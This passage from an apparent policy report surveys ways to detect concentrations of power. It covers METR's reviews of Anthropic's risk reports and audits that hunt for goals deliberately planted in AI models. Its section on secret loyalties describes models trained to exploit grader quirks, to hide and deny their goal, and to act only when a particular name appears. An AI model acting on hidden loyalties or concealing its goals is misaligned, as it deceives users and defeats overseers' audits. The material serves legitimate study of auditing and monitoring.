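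METR also admitted it had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. The public got the report 46 days after the attack began. A full inquiry, including into whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings first, according to The Decoder.

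### What METR found at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

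They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

This review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

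METR's next assessment went much deeper. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders need this kind of evidence to judge how soon a company could do without most of its researchers, and so without most potential whistleblowers.

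Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the group found most informative, though METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

Access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic was less sure in its private report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may have been correct, but it hid how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of 2.

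METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

A company can also be honestly mistaken about its own systems. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

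### Searching a model for a secret loyalty

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to covertly serve the interests of a particular person or organisation. It might answer millions of ordinary questions honestly and then, when asked to check a company's security, ignore a weakness that this person or organisation wants to exploit. The access lists and computing ledger could look normal, because the loyalty is in the model itself.

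Researchers test whether auditors could find a hidden goal by planting one in a model and asking others to discover it. In a blind test that Anthropic published in March 2025, the planted goal was to get high scores from the programs that grade a model's answers during training, including by exploiting their supposed quirks. The researchers trained the model on invented documents that described these quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They also trained the model not to admit its goal.

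Four teams then searched for the goal without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and training data found it. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This suggests that inside access matters a great deal, but one team's failure is little evidence of how often conversation alone would be enough.

Later that year Anthropic gave similar work to an AI agent. The agent identified the planted goal in 13% of attempts. When another system pooled the findings of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have found the goal about as often, so the agent's attempts probably tended to miss the same things.

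AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, is a much broader test. It consists of 56 models, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. One of the behaviours is a secret geopolitical loyalty. None of the models reveals its hidden behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator examines the models with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare how much each kind of access helps.

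The investigator did best with tools that only require talking to the model, especially those that use other AI systems to write varied questions for it. Tools that examine the model's internal workings sometimes helped, but several tools that performed well on their own did little for the investigator. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught through example conversations, and behaviours were harder to find when the model had been better trained not to confess to them.

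These results need not contradict the 2025 test, because the losing team there lacked the training data as well as the weights. Searching the data for strange documents may have helped the winners more than studying the weights did. If so, Apollo is better placed than Transluce to find a planted goal at OpenAI, because Apollo's access includes relevant training data, while Transluce's terms list transcripts from training runs but not the data itself.

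A real plotter could make a model's loyalty much harder to find by having it affect the model's behavior only when a particular person's name comes up. If that happens in one conversation in a million, an auditor who samples 10,000 conversations at random has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Searching the training data would improve the odds, but the plotter might control which data the auditor receives.

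The experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. Most real models presumably have no secret loyalty, and an auditor who finds something odd has to work out whether a person planted it or training produced it by accident.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and places the strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report such dangers.

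New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Neither state requires an outside audit. Illinois will be the first state to do so. Its law, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, by evaluating models itself and fining companies. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it could be disputed whether the duties cover models that a company uses only in-house.

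These laws are poorly suited to misuse by a company's own leaders. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. A model that helps its developer's chief executive blackmail a minister is under human control, so it probably falls outside the definition unless it also helps with weapons of mass destruction. The main EU code of practice requires companies to assess the risks of loss of control, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. An executive's scheme might involve one of these, but the list doesn't require companies to investigate who gives their models orders.

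Illinois's audits could help if auditors examine access lists and the use of computing power. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own safety framework will not look for dangers the framework leaves out.

Government use is even harder for auditors to see. California's definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry that runs a model on its own classified network also keeps the logs, so auditors at the developer might see nothing of how soldiers use it.

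### How much access is enough?

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered critics by saying that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

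These are good reasons to keep some details out of a published report, but weaker reasons to withhold those details from auditors who have promised confidentiality, because auditors would need the computing ledger and training records to find a secret project.

The limits on talking to staff are even harder to defend. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. An employee who suspected an executive of misusing a model would therefore risk exposure to the managers they wanted to report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

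Apollo considers its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees by early October.

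Even with better access, auditors may not be able to tell whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" has run ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring this. Her objection has less force against audits for misuse by people, because checking who used a model and whether all the chip-hours are accounted for is closer to ordinary accounting.

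The remaining problem is who hears about findings that the public cannot see. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act against an executive but is still part of OpenAI's governance. METR depends on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can demand records and punish the bank. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

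## The routes compared

The table below compares the main cases. Warning time runs from when the first known outsider noticed something until the capability was usable. For Archegos it ends on the day the firm defaulted, and for the election money it ends with the primary that Alex Bores lost. An official action is a formal step such as an investigation, a permit or a sanction, not a press statement. Several of the cases involved no AI, and hardly any involved an attempt to seize power.

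| Case | First trace | First outsider to notice | First official action | Usable | Warning time | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | New road, April 2024 | The public, June 2024 | Turbine permits, July 2025 | September 2024 | 3 months | Company announcement |
| Horinger | Land clearing, October 2023 | Anyone following the opening ceremony, October 2023 | None known | June 2025 | 20 months | Ceremony, then satellites |
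| Megaspeed | New owner, November 2023 | Commerce Department, 2024 | Investigation, 2024 | As each shipment arrived | None for delivered chips | Suspicious activity, then a count of servers |
| Supermicro | Deliveries, April 2025 | BIS, date not public | Hold on shipments, date not public | As each shipment arrived | Unknown | Not public |
| Alabuga | Equipment arrives, August 2022 | Washington Post, November 2022 | Sanctions, December 2023 | September 2023 | 10 months | Officials, then a leak |
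| Drones in Russia | Freight firm, October 2024 | A lorry driver, on the road | Police raid, 1 June 2025 | 1 June 2025 | None for the authorities | The attack |
| Drones in Iran | Smuggling, dates unknown | Nobody known | Police raids, June 2025 | 13 June 2025 | Negative | The attack |
| Zurich accounts on Reddit | New accounts, November 2024 | Moderators, March 2025 | University's warning | November 2024 | −4 months | Confession |
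| Chinese police campaign | Fake posts, August 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | None known | August 2023 | −9 months | Operator's own reports, given to ChatGPT |
| Romania | Telegram channel, June 2024 | Electoral bureau, 20 November 2024 | Removal order, 20 November 2024 | 24 November 2024 | 4 days | Platform data and intelligence files |
| Porsche | Option contracts, dates not public | The public, October 2008 | Criminal charges, years later | 2009, as planned | At least 2 months | Porsche's own statement |
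| Archegos | Broken risk limit, April 2020 | Credit Suisse, April 2020 | SEC complaint, 2022 | March 2021 | 11 months | Default |
| AI election money | Donation, September 2025 | Readers of FEC filings, January 2026 | None known | June 2026 | 5 months | Required filings |
| OpenAI's test agents | Message board, 8 July 2026 | Not public | None before the attack | 11 July 2026 | Over 2 days, for anyone reading the messages | Transcripts, read afterwards |

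Outsiders had a definite warning in seven of the fourteen cases: Colossus, Horinger, Alabuga, Romania, Porsche, Archegos and the election money. Officials acted within the warning time only in Romania, where their order to remove unlabelled videos did not stop Georgescu from winning the first round.

The 20-month figure for Horinger applies only to the site's existence. Epoch AI published its estimate of the site's computing power in November 2026, about 17 months after the first building began running.

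### What each instrument can show

The next table rates intelligence (including open-source intelligence), export controls and audits on each route. The ratings are judgements based on the cases. The audit ratings assume that auditors have access, and they include the checks that platforms, AI companies and financial regulators make on the records they hold.

| Route | Instrument | Existence | Control | Purpose |
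|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Intelligence | Usually, above about 10 MW | Sometimes | Rarely |
| | Export controls | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |
| | Audits | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Autonomous weapons | Intelligence | Usually for factories, rarely for workshops | Usually for factories | Sometimes |
| | Export controls | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| | Audits | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
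| Influence operations | Intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| | Export controls | No | No | No |
| | Audits | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Financial capture | Intelligence | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| | Export controls | No | No | No |
| | Audits | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |

No instrument is rated higher than "sometimes" for detecting purpose. Export controls don't help detect influence operations or financial capture, because fake accounts and financial swaps don't have to pass through customs. Audits have the best ratings, but they depend most on permission. No international inspector has the right to open a Russian drone, and OpenAI decides what its assessors may see.

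### Does physical bulk give early warning?

Outsiders had months of notice about Horinger and Alabuga because large buildings take time to put up. Chinese officials also publish some construction milestones. A local government announced that an acceptance filing for Horinger's next building had been completed around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI used the announcement to predict that the building would be running by late December.

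Colossus and Megaspeed are the exceptions to the pattern that size gives early warning. Colossus was enormous, but xAI moved into an existing factory, which left outsiders only three months to notice it. Megaspeed's missing chips are worth about $1.7 billion, but they could travel in many ordinary shipments. Size therefore gives early warning mainly when the builder has to start on an empty site and keep everything in one place.

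Large quantities of chips may still show up in national trade statistics even when they are dispersed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries often record the same trade differently, for example when goods pass through a third port. Epoch published the comparison in September 2026, after any smuggled chips would have arrived.

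Outsiders can learn little about a facility's purpose from its size. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, since it is hard to work out the number and type of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images still allow broad estimates of capacity, but agreed that they cannot show the chips themselves. Outsiders knew early on what the Alabuga plant was for, but they learned it from officials, leaked papers and job adverts, not from its size.

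### Do leaks and accidents reveal more than monitoring?

The builders disclosed four of the fourteen cases: Colossus, Horinger, Porsche and the Zurich accounts. Three came to light through an attack or a default, and two because someone talked or was careless. Only three were found through monitors or required records: Megaspeed, Romania and the election money. How investigators discovered the other two is not public.

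People are also the best source of information about what a project is for. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that encrypted texts helped expose one chip-smuggling scheme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to look for secret AI projects, and says they should be ready in less than a year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on people: national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. The other three use security features built into the chips or separate devices attached to them, and still need a lot of research.

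Baker and colleagues say the weakness of the human layers is that nobody knows how well they would work. That depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. AI could reduce the number of accomplices, so leaks may be a less useful source in future than they were in the past.

Megaspeed and the election money count against the generalisation. The Commerce Department noticed Megaspeed within about 14 months without any known leak, and Greg Brockman's name appeared in federal filings months before the primary. Monitoring also makes leaks more useful, as satellite imagery did at Alabuga once analysts knew which halls to watch.

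### Are lawful routes visible but ignored?

Horinger and the election money fit this description well. But lawful activity is not always visible. Public First Action can legally keep most of its donors secret, and Archegos could legally keep its swaps off the public record, although lying to its banks was a crime.

Officials sometimes respond to activity that is visible but lawful. Renting advanced chips to Chinese companies was generally lawful and widely reported until BIS restricted it in November 2026. Visibility can lead to a new law, but making one usually takes longer than enforcing an existing one.

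Breaking the rules does not guarantee a response either. The Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, mentions reports of gas turbines at Colossus by 1 August 2024, a month before the site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to Floodlight, county officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, despite a longstanding federal policy that they do. The county issued permits for 15 of them eleven months after those reports.

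Legality matters mostly because it determines whose job it is to respond. When an activity breaks no rule, a monitor may see it but have nobody to report it to.

### Why the detection rates cannot be ranked

The earlier cases include detection rates of 25% for smuggled chips, 100% for large data centres and 62% for AI accounts on Reddit. Each rate is a share of something different, so the rates don't show that data centres are four times as easy to detect as smuggling.

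The 25% figure is Epoch AI's assumption, and it is a share of the computing power that smugglers moved rather than of the number of smuggling cases. Those shares can differ widely. Supermicro and Megaspeed are two of the twelve known cases (17%) but account for 89% of the computing power in them.

Joshua Clymer's classifier recognised 100% of the data centres above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images, but someone had already chosen the places to photograph. If a monitor had images of only half the sites in a country, the same classifier would find about half of them.

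Reddit banned 62% of the Zurich team's accounts within two weeks. It recognised none of them as part of an operation, so the detection rate for operations, rather than accounts, would be zero.

Comparing the routes fairly would require measuring the same quantity for each, such as the chance of noticing a project of a given size before it is usable. Nuclear inspectors set targets of roughly this kind, but nobody has measured such a quantity for any of the four routes.

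### The cases nobody found

The first table includes only cases that somebody discovered or disclosed, so it would miss a careful group that had no leaks, launched no attack and never ran out of money. This bias makes leaks look more effective at exposing projects than they are, since a secret project without a leak is less likely to become a case. It also makes builders look more careless than they are.

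Monitors can compare independent lists to estimate how much they are missing, as ecologists do when they count fish. Suppose one agency finds 20 smuggling rings and another finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second agency found 5 of the first agency's 20, or 25%. If its 15 are also 25% of all the rings, the total is 60. The two agencies know of 30 between them, so another 30 would remain undiscovered.

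The method fails if the lists are not independent. Epoch AI has one list of chips leaving the supply chain and another of chips on sale in China. Five cases appear on both, but largely because the same sources described both ends of each deal.

A more direct test is to plant something and see whether anyone notices. The Zurich team's experiment on Reddit was unintentionally a test of this kind. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, ran one deliberately in 2009. Its investigators set up a front company, bought a dozen sensitive military and dual-use items from American sellers, and mailed harmless copies of some of them abroad. No one stopped the parcels. BIS could test chip sellers in the same way. The results would still somewhat overstate how detectable smuggling is, because a government tester may be less inventive than a smuggler with millions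 of dollars at stake.

### What intelligence agencies may already know

Most dates in the first table are when the public learned something. Governments may have known earlier, so some warning times may be longer than the table suggests. The first press report on Alabuga relied on officials, and Epoch AI notes a long gap between the hold on Supermicro's shipments and the public indictment.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the US government knows about China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate, but offers one of its own in case the government does not. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department work with the intelligence agencies to find out how many chips smugglers move, where and for whom, and then share leads with BIS and the industry. The proposal suggests that, as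 far as outsiders could see, such cooperation was weak at the time.

Secret intelligence offers little reassurance. Russia and Iran both have large security services, and neither found the drones in its own country in time. And if American officials did know about Alabuga well before November 2022, they had even longer than 13 months to prepare sanctions, which would make the slow response harder to excuse.

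Secret evidence is also hard to use. Romania's president had to declassify intelligence files before the public could judge them, and the Venice Commission later advised courts not to cancel elections based on classified intelligence alone.

### Taking the least watched route

People who want to avoid monitoring change their methods. Archegos switched from shares to swaps as it neared the disclosure threshold, and Chinese companies that could not buy chips rented them abroad.

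States do the same with nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between three strategies. A state that hedges builds up lawful civilian technology and postpones the decision to make a bomb. A state that hides builds one in secret, and a state that sprints builds one quickly and in the open. Strong monitoring encourages hedging. If monitoring suddenly improves, a state that is already hiding may stop, or it may sprint before anyone can intervene.

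Average detection rates are misleading because people can choose the route that is least likely to be detected. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of attempts through computing power, 60% through autonomous weapons, 50% through financial capture and 10% through influence operations. Someone who picked a route at random would face a 50% chance of detection. Someone who knew these rates would choose influence operations and face a 10% chance, even if monitors improved the rate for computing power from 80% to 95%.

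Closing the easy routes is worthwhile even if others stay open, because the routes are poor substitutes for one another. No one can hold a capital city with a hundred thousand fake accounts, and a drone maker cannot easily become a grid operator's main creditor. Switching routes takes time and money, and the new route may lead to a weaker kind of power.

Combining routes increases the chance that at least one will be exposed. If someone needs three routes and each carries an independent 30% chance of exposure, the chance of avoiding exposure on all three is only about 34%. But exposure on one route may not reveal the plan. BIS might see a chip rental, the SEC a stake in a drone maker and the FEC a donation, all of them lawful. Someone would have to connect the three to detect the plan, and no American agency is responsible for doing so.

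### When the monitor is the one seizing power

An agency that combined chip sales, bank records and social media data would be very useful to a government that wanted to seize power itself. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing, using methods that keep the underlying data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

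Governments run the intelligence services, the export controls and many of the audits, so if the government is the threat, most of the second table no longer applies. In 2011, South Africa's intelligence chiefs wanted to investigate the Guptas, but their minister stopped them. The remaining checks are courts, legislatures, journalists and whistleblowers.

These can be enough, as a case in South Korea that did not depend on AI shows. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had entered the building and voted unanimously to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Opposition politicians had warned for months that he was planning martial law, and his office had dismissed the idea.

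The vote succeeded partly because the soldiers did not clear the chamber. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon disputed. Armed drones that obeyed only the president would have carried out such an order. Yoon announced martial law on television, so the attempt was obvious immediately, but stopping it depended on people who could refuse orders.

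The remaining monitors also depend on the government for some of their information. Lawmakers need ministries to answer their questions, and courts need someone to bring a case. Private researchers can buy satellite images, but governments license the satellites and can restrict which images the operators sell. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme.

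Arms control offers one way around this. Under several treaties that Baker describes, the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia inspected each other's weapons, so neither government had to trust monitors that the other controlled. Foreign governments could likewise watch for a domestic seizure of power, although the people seizing power would probably dismiss their warnings as interference. Within a country, giving the opposition a right to see audit results would have a similar effect, provided the government could not withdraw that right in a crisis.

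### Why warnings go unheeded

Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), found that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack but could not distinguish them from many misleading ones. The signs looked obvious only afterwards. Alabuga's halls were similarly hard to recognise in 2022, when satellite images showed two ordinary buildings.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, and less often from the people who collect or analyse it. Credit Suisse fits his account closely, because its staff calculated the danger correctly but nobody with authority acted on it for eleven months.

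False alarms make leaders harder to convince. In May 1973 Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come, and in October its leaders hesitated over the real one. When a threat is rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms, so officials who learn from experience will tend to discount real warnings too.

Sometimes better detection would not change what leaders do, because they already accept the warning but think the consequences of acting on it would be too serious. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department drafted a measure to restrict the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centres, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths.

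A small threat can get a faster response than a large one if it is easier to act on. FDD's *Covert Chinese Networks Fearmonger About Data Centers* (2026) describes the accounts that used ChatGPT to turn Americans against data centres. OpenAI believes a Chinese technology company working for provincial governments ran the operation, and gave it the lowest rating for reach. That same month, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate Chinese efforts to manipulate opinion on data centres (The Washington Times, 2026). Writing a letter takes a senator little effort, whereas sanctions over Alabuga required the United States and the EU to act against a company's trade.

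In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that governments prevented. He concluded that broad warnings of a growing danger rarely lead to action, and that prevention usually required specific information about a plot and leaders who were willing to listen. This limits the value of satellite monitoring, which is better at showing that an industry is growing than at identifying what one builder intends to do next month.

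Governments could hesitate less by agreeing on the response in advance. For example, a treaty could require that any undeclared site above 10 MW be inspected within 30 days, with an export ban if the owner refuses. The rule would sometimes punish an innocent owner, and a government could still ignore it. But an official who followed it would not have to prove a plot or take personal responsibility for a false alarm. Researchers have paid less attention to planning the response than to detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, end their analysis at the point where monitors find a violation and leave the response to others.

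### Concealment may improve faster than detection

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of a race between hiding a nuclear weapons programme and finding it. They give each side a score and subtract one from the other:

gap = ability to evade detection − ability to detect

Evasion starts at 20 and detection at 50, so monitors begin well ahead. AI, 3D printing and better design software then raise the evasion score along an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120. The detection score stays flat until an upgrade lifts it, because monitoring has improved in steps, usually after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme, for example, led to the additional protocol.

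Monitors in the model detect 55% of attempts when the scores are equal and never fewer than 10%. States make an attempt about once every 20 years at first, and up to four times as often once evasion is far ahead.

The model compares two upgrade plans. The usual one adds 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The ambitious one adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. It also makes detection more reliable whenever monitors are ahead.

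| Evasion score initially doubles every | Evasion overtakes detection, usual upgrades | Evasion overtakes detection, ambitious upgrades | Chance of an undetected programme within ten years, usual upgrades | Same chance, ambitious upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | After 6.3 years | Not within ten years | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | After 4.4 years | After 7.2 years | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | After 1.1 years | After 1.4 years | 76% | 59% |

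In the fastest scenario, the ambitious plan delays the crossover by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then gain more from controlling the technology or giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb than from buying better detectors.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured either score. The seven-month figure comes from the progress of AI models, which may not translate into skill at hiding a factory. Better language models do not reduce the size of a centrifuge hall, for example. AI also helps monitors, who already use it to search satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog worry that inspection agencies adopt such tools slowly, because the agencies have to validate the tools and get consent from states that guard their secrets.

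The argument is stronger for computing power than for most physical equipment, because the computing power needed for a given capability does shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to let developers reach dangerous capabilities with fewer chips, and better chips to fit the same computing power into smaller buildings. Suppose a capability needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement halves every year. After 3.3 years it would need 10,000, which is about the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. A year later it would need about 5,000, and satellites might miss a site that small.

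Of the three tasks that Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty must accomplish, finding hidden chips is therefore the first to become unworkable. The second task, supervising chips in declared sites, still works when a violation needs fewer chips because it covers each chip individually. The third, tracking new chips from the factory, is feasible because a handful of companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. But tracking has to begin before the chips disperse, and it cannot recover those that smugglers have already moved.

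Timing also matters in Allison and Herzog's model. When evasion is improving quickly, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. Governments that wait for a crisis before paying for better monitoring would lose most of that benefit.
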